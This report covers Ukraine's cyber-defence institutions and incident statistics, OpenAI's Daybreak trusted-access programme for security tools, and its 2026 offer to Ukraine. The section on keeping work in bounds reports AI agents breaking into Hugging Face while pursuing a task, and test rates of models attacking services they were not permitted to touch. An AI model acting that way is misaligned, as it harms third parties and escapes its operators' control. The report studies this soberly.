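# Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and its cyber defence partnerships with Western AI companies

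## The ministry, Ukraine's cyber defenders and the attacks they face

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation puts public services online, makes policy for telecommunications and the technology industry, and deals directly with foreign technology companies. On 23 September 2026 the American developer OpenAI announced that it would work with the ministry to give Ukrainian teams access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme of AI tools for cyber defence. The ministry does not run the national team that responds to cyber incidents, and Ukrainian law does not count it among the country's main cybersecurity bodies. But it has been good at bringing new technology into government quickly, and for most of its existence it had a minister the president listened to.

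### The ministry and its leaders

Ukraine created the ministry in 2019, after Volodymyr Zelenskyy won the presidency. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had handled digital affairs for Zelenskyy's campaign, took charge of it and, as DW reported, kept the post through several government reshuffles. The ministry's best-known product is Diia, an app and web portal that moved public services, identity documents and signatures online. UNITED24 Media credits Fedorov with leading the work on it. In *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*, a column on 100 days of the ministry's work, the present minister, Ferchuk (2026), counted more than 32 million uses of Diia services in that time.

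The ministry's responsibilities extend well beyond Diia. It developed Diia.City, a special legal framework for technology firms, and Ferchuk lists 116 grants from the defence technology cluster Brave1, worth over 963 million hryvnias, among the ministry's recent results. Some of that money went to radars and air-to-air missiles, so the ministry is also involved in weapons development.

Its officials tend to approach companies personally and publicly. In February 2022 Fedorov asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink satellite terminals, and the first ones arrived within days. Officials have continued this practice since he left. Less than a week after the OpenAI announcement, Euronews' *Kyiv's digital minister* (2026) reported in its headline an offer to let Europe use Ukraine as an "AI sandbox", a place where developers can try out new systems.

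In *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?*, an Ekonomichna Pravda article on the change of minister, Ihor Pylypiv writes that the ministry was, in effect, created for Fedorov. He argues that its influence rested largely on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to the president. Fedorov often said that much of the ministry's work would have been impossible without Zelenskyy's support.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* (2026) reports that Fedorov gave up the digital post on 13 January 2026 and became defence minister the next day, and that his deputy Oleksandr Borniakov, who had been at the ministry since its founding, became acting minister. Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov from the defence post after six months, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*. Yulia Svyrydenko lost the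 premiership in the same reshuffle, as RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle* reported.

On 16 July parliament chose Oksana Ferchuk rather than Borniakov as permanent minister, Censor.NET reported in *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry* (2026). Ferchuk had spent the previous year as deputy defence minister for digital development, and she is the first head of the digital ministry from outside Fedorov's original team. She had been minister for two months when OpenAI made its announcement, and she was still writing as minister on 9 November 2026.

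### Who defends what

Ukraine's 2017 cybersecurity law names ten main bodies. The fullest public account of them is *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, a review of the national cybersecurity system by the National Security and Defense Council, through which the president coordinates security policy. Eight of the ten are military or law enforcement bodies. The review states that the Ministry of Digital Transformation is not one of the ten, but the ministry has a say in strategy through its seat on the National Coordination Centre for Cybersecurity, the council's working body. In 2025 the ministry set up a directorate for cyber protection and cloud services. It also initiated a project office for the Tallinn Mechanism, through which donor states pay for the defence of Ukraine's civilian networks.

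The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (the State Service) handles the daily work of civilian cyber defence. It sets standards, monitors government networks and, since a change in the law in March 2025, can issue binding orders to system owners. CERT-UA, the national computer emergency response team, is part of the State Service. A regional council that finds malicious software on its machines, for example, should report it to CERT-UA.

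The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) handles the counter-intelligence side of these attacks. It investigates incidents that affect state security, coordinates the response to cyber espionage and sabotage, and may covertly check whether critical infrastructure is ready for an attack. The defence ministry and the General Staff protect military networks and have their own response team. They also want a separate branch, the Cyber Forces. The bill to establish it had passed only its first reading when defence officials asked deputies for support in April 2026, according to the Verkhovna Rada Committee on Digital Transformation's transcript of the hearing, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026). The National Police handle cybercrime, and the central bank runs a response team for the financial sector.

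Businesses own a large share of the critical infrastructure that these bodies protect, meaning the systems that essential services such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications depend on. By the end of 2025 the state register listed more than 4,600 critical infrastructure sites in 24 sectors. The law requires owners to protect their systems, detect and document incidents, and in certain cases report them to CERT-UA. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, however, the law provides no effective penalties for owners who neglect these duties.

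This limits what the ministry can do by itself. It can negotiate access to a foreign tool and vouch for the people who receive it, but the tool becomes useful only when analysts at the State Service or engineers at a power company, who do not work for the ministry, start using it.

### Attacks and their effects

Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine began in 2014. In December 2015 attackers who had broken into the networks of three regional power distributors remotely opened circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity for several hours. On 24 February 2022, as the full-scale invasion started, another attack disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, cutting off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. According to the council's review, this attack was meant to paralyse the command of Ukrainian troops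 in the first hours of the invasion.

The attack that affected the most people hit the mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023 and left 24 million subscribers without service. In December 2024, attackers tried to destroy the data in the Ministry of Justice's state registers. An SBU official told the April 2026 hearing that there had been a real danger of losing a very large amount of information, and that the SBU and the State Service had restored it together. In March 2025, a destructive attack on the state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, disabled its online services for a long time, though the trains kept running.

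Ferchuk writes that a single attack cannot break the state's digital system because no single database holds "everything about everyone". The registers attack only partly supports her claim. Most of the system kept working, but one intrusion put a whole group of related legal records at risk.

Few damage figures are available beyond these famous cases. The council found that most Ukrainian organisations either never calculate what an attack cost them or do not disclose it, so its review relied instead on a survey of 317 experts from state bodies, local authorities and the defence forces. They gave the highest ratings to the digital consequences of the 2025 attacks (system outages and damaged or leaked data) and did not consider physical harm significant.

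Russian priorities have also changed. According to the same review, Russian hackers in 2025 mostly sought lasting access to government, infrastructure and military networks to collect intelligence, and large destructive attacks became infrequent. The council judges this quieter activity more dangerous because it is harder to detect. It also reports that APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, has used malware in which a language model writes harmful code while the program runs. It found that AI had so far done little more for defenders than speed up analysts' routine tasks.

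### What 6,000 incidents a year means

CERT-UA handled 5,927 cyber incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day, 37.4% more than in 2024. Coverage of the OpenAI agreement repeated the figure often, but in varying terms. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026) gave it as almost 6,000 cyberattacks, then as almost 16 attempts a day. On the Russian trade site SecurityLab, Antipov's *ИИ OpenAI выходит на реальный киберфронт. Украина получит доступ к Daybreak* (2026) attributed to the Ukrainian representative Dmytro Kushneruk a figure of about 6,000 "serious" attacks a year. dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* (2026), which did not cover the agreement, also mixed its terms, comparing 5,927 "incidents" in 2025 with 4,315 "attacks" in 2024, although both numbers come from the same series.

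CERT-UA grades incidents by severity, and its grades do not support calling them "serious". *Cyber Threats*, a half-yearly report by the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine, gives the breakdown for each half of 2025. The last column below gives the full-year totals.

| Severity | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
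| High | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Medium | 2,944 | 2,895 | 5,839 |
| Low | 67 | 9 | 76 |
| Total | 3,018 | 2,909 | 5,927 |

Twelve incidents in the year reached the top two grades, an average of one a month. Nearly all the others were graded "medium", a category so broad that it is little help in judging any single case.

Judging by the categories in the same report, the incidents CERT-UA counts include phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening a file), the distribution of malicious software, actual infection with it, and the compromise of an account or a whole system. A wave of infected emails can therefore enter the statistics even if nobody opens one. The term "handled" also covers different responses. A State Service official told the April hearing that the service had given practical help in some of the 5,927 cases, while it had "simply recorded" and blocked others.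 The council notes that the national classification of incidents and the standard reporting forms still need work.

The total is also too low because military units deal with many incidents themselves. The State Service warns that the fall it recorded in attacks on the defence sector does not reflect the real situation.

Other agencies use different measures. The SBU reported 3,010 cyberattacks and critical incidents for 2025, and ArmyInform's *In 2025, SSU Cyber Specialists Repelled More Than 3,000 Enemy Cyberattacks* (2026) puts the agency's total since the start of the full-scale invasion at more than 14,000. CERT-UA recorded only one critical incident in 2025, so the two agencies clearly define "critical" differently. Their totals can't be meaningfully added because outsiders don't know how many cases appear in both. A news item from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine,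 *Ukrainian Experience is Changing Global Cybersecurity* (2026), gives the figure of 5,900 incidents alongside a claim that Ukrainian bodies repel "dozens" of targeted attacks every day, though even two dozen a day would come to more than 8,700 a year. Microsoft counts the organisations and users affected, and on that measure it ranked Ukraine third in the world for the first half of 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна увійшла до трійки найбільш атакованих в кіберпросторі країн* (2026).

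The State Cyber Protection Centre, the State Service's monitoring arm, places sensors in the networks of government bodies and critical infrastructure, which send signs of suspicious activity to its analysts, according to the centre's *The Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre has published its annual report* (2026). Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026) reports that the centre processed 141.5 million security events in the first half of 2026, which produced about 9,500 alerts and eventually 248 incidents. How large the threat appears therefore depends on whether one counts events, alerts or incidents.

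CERT-UA's latest total is 3,309 incidents in the first half of 2026, up 9.6% from the first half of 2025, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026). That is about 18 a day. Local authorities, government organisations, the security and defence sector, and the energy sector recorded the most.

These numbers don't clearly show whether the defenders are winning. Incidents in the top two severity grades fell from 59 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the total rose. Better defence would produce that pattern, but so would attackers switching from wrecking systems to hiding in them. Part of the rise may also come from new sensors, since the State Service connected 24 more organisations to its network monitoring in 2025.

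### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a hospital lets patients book appointments online, and each booking's number appears in the address of its page. A patient who changes the last digit sees a stranger's appointment, because the software doesn't check who is asking. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw, such as a short program that tries every possible number and saves each page. A patch is a change to the software that fixes the flaw, in this case by adding the missing check. The hospital's system remains vulnerable until the hospital installs the patch, even if the developer finished it weeks ago.

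Attackers exploit that delay. In August 2025 details appeared of a vulnerability in WinRAR, a widely used file compression program. It let a malicious archive place an extra file in a folder of the attacker's choosing, typically the one whose contents Windows runs at the next login. By September CERT-UA was finding emails with a working exploit attached. The first attack it recorded came from a group it tracks as UAC-0010, which the council links to Russia's Federal Security Service, and other groups soon adopted the same method. The council reports that criminals in 2025 were also still getting in through Microsoft Office flaws discovered in 2017.

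Ukrainian defenders already find more flaws than their colleagues fix. In the first half of 2026, the State Cyber Protection Centre scanned systems at 85 organisations and found 1,746 vulnerabilities, of which 44% were outdated or vulnerable components and 20% were configuration errors. Separate audits of 71 systems found 844 shortcomings. By late July, the organisations had fixed about a quarter of the problems. A tool that only found more flaws would be of limited help, because the organisations are short of people and time to fix those already found.

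Not every attack needs a software flaw. Social engineering, or deceiving people, accounted for 31% of CERT-UA's incidents in the first half of 2026, and malware distribution accounted for another 33%, according to InternetUA's *Кібератаки хакерів на українців зосередилися на чотирьох напрямках* (2026). Some attackers built fake CERT-UA pages offering a "security update" that gave them remote control of the victim's device. Software patches can't prevent this kind of deception, though good monitoring may detect what the attackers do afterwards.

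The hospital could also commission a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester would probably try the same trick with the booking numbers, and might write much the same program as a thief would. Unlike a thief, the tester has the hospital's permission and reports the flaw so that somebody can fix it.

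## Trusted access: how OpenAI decides who may use its cyber tools

A penetration tester and a thief may ask an AI model for the same program, and the model cannot verify whether the target system's owner has given permission. OpenAI addresses this through trusted access, giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Daybreak is its trusted access programme for security work.

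A developer with a capable model has alternatives to vetting users. It could publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. A volunteer software project would then get the same help as a bank, but the developer could not check users or withdraw the model. The developer could also offer everyone a version that refuses all risky requests, which would make vetting unnecessary but would refuse security testers as well as thieves. Or it could keep the model private, so only its own staff could use it to look for flaws.

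OpenAI combines these approaches. It sells its general-purpose models with safeguards that block much security work, and loosens those safeguards for people it has vetted.

### Why refusals also hurt defenders

People fixing a security flaw often need to know exactly how an attacker would use it. For example, a hospital engineer may ask a model for a program that tries every booking number, to confirm that a flaw is real and later that the patch works. If the model refuses, the engineer must write the program by hand or skip the test. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

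OpenAI's products can refuse a request at two layers. Filters outside the model screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how these layers affect requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a mainline model, completed 1.5% of the requests with both layers in place and 2.0% without the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to accept more of this work, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3%.

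OpenAI wrote this test itself, and it measures only whether a model complies. One sample request was for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and reads a browser's saved cookies. A tester could use it to show the hospital what malicious software on a doctor's laptop might reach, but a thief with an approved account could use it to take over the doctor's accounts. The 95% compliance rate would help the thief as much as the tester.

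Some researchers think developers have been too wary of such skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that defenders have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and argues that most AI developers ignore the value of doing the same with AI. This is a good reason to build models that can attack, but it doesn't settle who should be able to use them.

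### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI announced a trusted access pilot in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. It called GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable model yet for cyber work and noted that models could now work alone for hours or days. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model made specifically for security. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Even so, the company gave the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

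Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI stated its principle more carefully, saying that defenders should have broad access but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". At the end of April it said that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders". AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised its rival Anthropic for restricting its own model in the same way.

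Daybreak launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 10 August, OpenAI added the current tiers, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for more sensitive tasks such as penetration tests.

### Who gets in

Organisations can apply for either tier. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply only for Blue, though a few may hold Red access as an exception. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, an organisation may have to describe its security expertise, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity for others. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

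OpenAI has published the most detail about the route for individuals. The applicant needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. Enrolment turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message, so an attacker can't sign in with a stolen password. The applicant then takes an identity check, but OpenAI may still turn down someone who passes. Organisations go through a separate process.

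The checks can go wrong. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing Blue access after more than a month because of a fault OpenAI confirmed. The user then failed the repeat check, and support staff said they could not change the result. Another user reported the same problem on 19 August. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, but losing access during an attack would be serious for a team that relied on the tool.

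Approval takes effect only after an administrator switches Daybreak on for chosen staff or projects. People using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may also have to turn it on for a particular request.

### What Blue and Red allow

Blue covers the daily work of a security team: sorting reported flaws by urgency, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents and checking patches. It gives users mainline models that refuse fewer requests, but no specialised cyber model. Red adds penetration tests, simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, research into unknown flaws and exploits written to prove that a flaw is real.

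The models have changed since OpenAI announced its agreement with Ukraine.

| Tier | September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Mainline models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals; Astra with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, not yet open to every Red customer; GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.6-Cyber for all Red organisations; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber for existing users; mainline models, including Astra, with fewer refusals |

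Astra is the mainline model OpenAI launched in September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the top cyber capability level in OpenAI's own scheme for rating dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached only "High".

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI rates it Critical too. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that the model went first to selected Red customers and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. By default, customers' software can send requests to the model only from approved networks.

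Blue users get fewer refusals only on weaker models, such as GPT-6 Sol. If a hospital's security team with Blue access uses Astra or one of the newer GPT-6.2 models, it gets the same safeguards as any other customer. OpenAI is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users, but until it does, many ordinary defenders will face the refusals that trusted access was meant to remove.

### Keeping the work in bounds

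Daybreak users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A tester hired to examine a hospital's booking site, for example, may not go on to attack the company that runs the hospital's payroll. Users may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI's abuse policy bans work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given.

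OpenAI says it enforces these rules through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations (formal declarations by the user). According to its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also trained the model to be more conservative with people the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI does not specify in the August announcement or on the help page what evidence would lead it to withdraw a user's access, or how the user could appeal.

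Daybreak approval does not include "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store a customer's requests. Stored requests can help OpenAI investigate misuse, but they may also describe flaws the customer has not yet fixed, so an approved organisation also has to trust OpenAI with that information.

Checking users does not control what the model does while it works. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task they had been given. OpenAI later built a test that surrounds a hard assignment with poorly protected services that the model is not allowed to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did. That is a large improvement, though measured only in OpenAI's own test. GPT-5.6-Cyber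 was the main Red model when the company announced the Ukrainian agreement.

OpenAI advises customers to run security agents in isolated environments, away from sensitive working systems and the open internet. It also encourages them to use an automatic review that can block destructive actions. A well-staffed security company can follow this advice fairly easily, but a small utility might find it harder to set up a separate copy of its systems for testing.

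### The $1 billion commitment

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI addressed the shortage of money and staff by committing $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It aimed for the access to be used up within six months. It started with the United States, giving priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, charities and the maintainers of open-source software, and planned to extend the offer to partner countries "in the coming weeks". The Ukrainian announcement came 20 days later.

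At that point, thousands of people in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak. A workspace is a shared account, so the number of separate organisations may be lower. Those approved included defence organisations, law enforcement and cybersecurity companies.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes the $1 billion as credits, which pay for use of the company's own products. A utility can't use them to hire an engineer or replace an old controller, and supplying them may cost OpenAI less than their stated value. The September announcement doesn't say how the total is split between model use and training.

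The help might resemble a smaller offer OpenAI made earlier, after attacks on American water systems. It offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI says teams used this to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that they worked, while the water kept running. It has also begun a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information among American public bodies, to train local government and water system staff.

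### The defender's window

OpenAI is hurrying because of what it calls the "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use AI to close security gaps before attackers exploit them. It made this case in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on 27 August that Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies had joined the warning.

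The case for Daybreak rests on three premises:

- Attackers will soon have models about as capable as those that defenders can use today.
- Defenders who get access before then can turn it into enough fixes to make a difference.
- Checking users keeps the strongest tools away from attackers in the meantime.

Anthropic also forecasts that attackers will soon catch up. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models as capable as Anthropic's own restricted one, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's progress makes this plausible. Its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, fell short of the Critical level in August, but Astra, a general-purpose model, had reached it by the start of September. However, both companies sell security tools and benefit from a sense of urgency, so their forecasts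 are weaker evidence than tests of models that attackers can already get.

Vetting would not prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public. A Russian hacking group could run the model on its own machines without applying for access, and could try to train away any refusals.

It is much less certain that defenders can fix enough flaws in time. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of getting access to its model, and the company reported in June that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Those first partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, while Ukrainian organisations, with far less money, were already leaving most of their known flaws unfixed.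 OpenAI accepts that fixing flaws matters more than finding them, but credits alone won't give a power company time to shut down a machine and update it.

Verification probably keeps out many criminals, and security keys make it harder to steal an approved account. But a state intelligence service could apply through a front company with a plausible business, or recruit somebody who already has access. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, and argues that the benefit to defenders justifies it.

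The value of the checks also depends on how far attackers lag behind defenders. If attackers were years behind, defenders could wait for better safeguards. Once freely available models are as good as the restricted ones, checks on OpenAI's customers will withhold little from attackers and mainly slow defenders down. If Anthropic's forecast is right, models as good as its first restricted one could be freely available by the middle of 2027, though the restricted models will have improved by then. Early access is therefore worth having for Ukraine, whose attackers include well-funded state agencies, if its organisations can install patches much faster than they did in the first half of 2026.

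### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the start, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

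The company believed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses before it released such a model widely, but said in June that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It still added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing that month, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

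A Ukrainian regional power company would fall far short of that number. Anthropic's approach could still help the company indirectly, because fixing a flaw in a common operating system protects everyone who installs the update, but it would not fix the company's own configuration errors, such as a badly set firewall. OpenAI's approach lets smaller organisations look for those errors themselves, but it also gives more people a tool they could misuse or lose control of.

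Under both approaches, a private company decides who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in a field where advantage had come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. Google has since adopted a similar policy, offering its Gemini 4 Argon model first to vetted defenders.

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI narrowed in the autumn. On 6 October, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic announced three tiers that security teams could apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1, a later model. It had previously been open only to some vetted American organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest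 tier, according to Anthropic's support page, although the model's safeguards vary by tier. OpenAI had argued for broader access, but it offers individuals no specialised cyber model through its normal application process and requires separate approval for its strongest one.

Governments can also restrict access. In 2026 the United States used an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By late August Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 for defenders, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

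## The September 2026 agreement and what Ukrainian teams receive

Dmytro Kushneruk and Sasha Baker announced OpenAI's offer to Ukraine on 23 September 2026, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Kushneruk is Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Baker runs national security policy at OpenAI and once held a senior post in the US Department of Defense.

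OpenAI said in its announcement, *OpenAI extends cyber access to Ukraine for civilian defense*, that it would give the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure against cyberattacks. It would work with the ministry to give Ukrainian teams tools to identify vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes more quickly.

Little is public about how the two sides negotiated. Earlier that month, OpenAI had promised to extend its $1 billion commitment to partner countries, and Ukraine was probably one of those it had in mind. The ministry's role is also unclear. Kushneruk is a diplomat, not a ministry employee, and "working with" the ministry could mean anything from letting it choose the users to having it pass on their applications.

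### The offer item by item

OpenAI described the tools' purpose and general type. The BBC reported that Ukraine pays nothing and that its access includes GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Stan (2026) in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, published on the technology site The Next Web. The Taiwanese article *OpenAI免費援贈烏克蘭AI工具 強化網路基礎設施防禦* (何, 2026) also described the tools as free and listed the tasks Kushneruk expected them to help with. On the Russian trade site SecurityLab, Antipov summed up the offer as powerful models, training and technical support.

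| Item | What Ukraine is due to get | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Access to Daybreak for the Government of Ukraine | OpenAI |
| Tools | Help with finding vulnerabilities and with developing and testing fixes | OpenAI |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | The BBC, through Stan |
| Price | Free | The BBC, through Stan; also 何 |
| Training and technical support | Both, without details | Antipov |
| Permitted purpose | Cyber defence of civilian infrastructure | OpenAI |

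何 cites the BBC elsewhere in the article, so the two reports of a free offer probably go back to one source.

OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to defenders through Daybreak Blue, so if the BBC is right about the model, Ukrainian teams should get at least that tier. But a team can use Sol without Red, so the BBC's report is not evidence that Ukrainians can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some other customers seem to have more access. 何 writes that OpenAI lets certain European companies and British banks use its most advanced cyber models.

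The value of free access also depends on how much use it covers. OpenAI normally charges business customers by how much its models read and write, so an agent that spends hours working through a large program can be expensive. A modest monthly allowance might be enough for a hospital that wants to check its booking site, but it would not go far for a government team with dozens of old programs to review. Ukrainian organisations would still have to pay the staff who check the results, and perhaps for separate copies of their systems on which to test fixes safely.

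Antipov mentioned training and technical support, both of which the $1 billion commitment covers, so he may have been describing OpenAI's general programme rather than a specific promise to Ukraine. Training could matter a great deal to organisations that are short of specialists, but the term could cover anything from a two-hour webinar to an OpenAI engineer spending a month with CERT-UA.

As part of the same commitment, OpenAI said in September that more than 35 products and services from its partners would bring Daybreak's models into tools that companies already use. A small water utility might find such a product easier to adopt than its own Daybreak account, especially if the seller also runs it. It is unclear whether the Ukrainian offer covers these products.

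OpenAI offered access to the Government of Ukraine, but businesses own a large share of the infrastructure it says it wants to protect, and it is unclear whether they qualify. An electricity distributor might get its own account, or it might have to let a government team examine its code, which would be slower and would need the company's consent.

### The tasks Kushneruk named

Kushneruk said Daybreak would help automate incident response, threat triage, log analysis, system inventory, code analysis and vulnerability checks. 何's Chinese text has "login analysis" for the third task. This is probably a slip, because Kushneruk went on to say that AI gives capable defenders a marked advantage in sifting large amounts of log data.

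A hypothetical attack illustrates these tasks. Suppose monitoring software at a regional power company raises 50 alerts overnight, one of them because an employee's account signed in from an unfamiliar address. Threat triage means deciding which alerts to investigate first. An analyst who picks the strange sign-in then checks the logs, which are computers' records of sign-ins, connections and commands, to see what the account did next. The logs may show that it reached a server nobody in the office recognises. The analyst could then use an up-to-date system inventory, a list of the company's machines and the software on them, to find out what the server does and which other machines depend on it.

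Incident response covers the steps that follow, such as disconnecting the server, resetting passwords, finding out how the intruder got in and restoring the service. If the intruder used a flaw in a program the company wrote itself, somebody has to read the code to find it, which is called code analysis. The company also needs to check the vulnerability to confirm that the suspected flaw is real and that the patch has removed it.

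A model could plausibly save the most time near the start of this process. In the first half of 2026, the State Service's monitoring centre recorded more than 50 alerts a day but only about one incident for every 38 alerts. If a model could reliably set aside the harmless alerts, analysts would have more time for the rest. But wrongly dismissing the strange sign-in would do more harm than reviewing it slowly, so the benefit depends on how often the model makes that mistake.

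OpenAI emphasised finding and fixing software flaws, which corresponds to only the last two of Kushneruk's six tasks. The other four are part of running a network day to day, and they would also help against the many attacks on Ukraine that involve no software flaw, such as password theft.

Trusted access may matter less for those four tasks. A standard model is unlikely to refuse to summarise a log or list the machines on a network, so a Ukrainian team would benefit mainly from the free use and training. Refusals become a problem when the team checks vulnerabilities. If Kushneruk meant proving a flaw with a working exploit, Blue would not be enough.

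Baker said the aim was to speed up the work of cyber defenders, not to replace them with AI. That would suit Ukrainian organisations that are short of staff, though it would not give analysts the authority to approve purchases of new equipment.

### From an offer to a working tool

OpenAI wrote its announcement in the future tense, saying it "will offer" access and "will provide" tools. Some coverage sounded more definite. The headline on Antipov's article described OpenAI's AI as entering "the real cyberfront", though the article's second sentence said only that Ukraine would get access.

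Once OpenAI approves access to Daybreak, staff still need to connect the tools to their code and logs, which may sit on networks deliberately isolated from the internet. A well-organised team might manage this in days, but a state enterprise with old equipment and strict security rules could take months.

OpenAI reported more about the rest of Europe. According to Stan, the company said that defenders in France, Germany, Poland and other countries were already using its cyber models, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had used them to find vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions share. OpenAI said all of those vulnerabilities had since been fixed. A comparable statement about Ukraine would name an organisation that used Daybreak and a flaw it fixed, or at least give the number of fixes.

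### What the two sides have not published

OpenAI and the ministry have not published a contract, a list of the agencies covered, the number of users, how long access lasts or the rules for handling Ukrainian code and data. Some secrecy is reasonable in wartime, because Russian hackers could use a list of the organisations with Daybreak to choose whose accounts to try to steal. A list of those without it might be just as useful to them. Ukraine could probably disclose the data rules and the length of access without helping an attacker.

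A contract would show what OpenAI has to deliver and how much notice it must give before withdrawing access. It might also settle who pays if an AI agent damages a working system. Without one, the word "agreement" slightly overstates the arrangement, because the public record shows only that OpenAI made an offer and a Ukrainian diplomat welcomed it.

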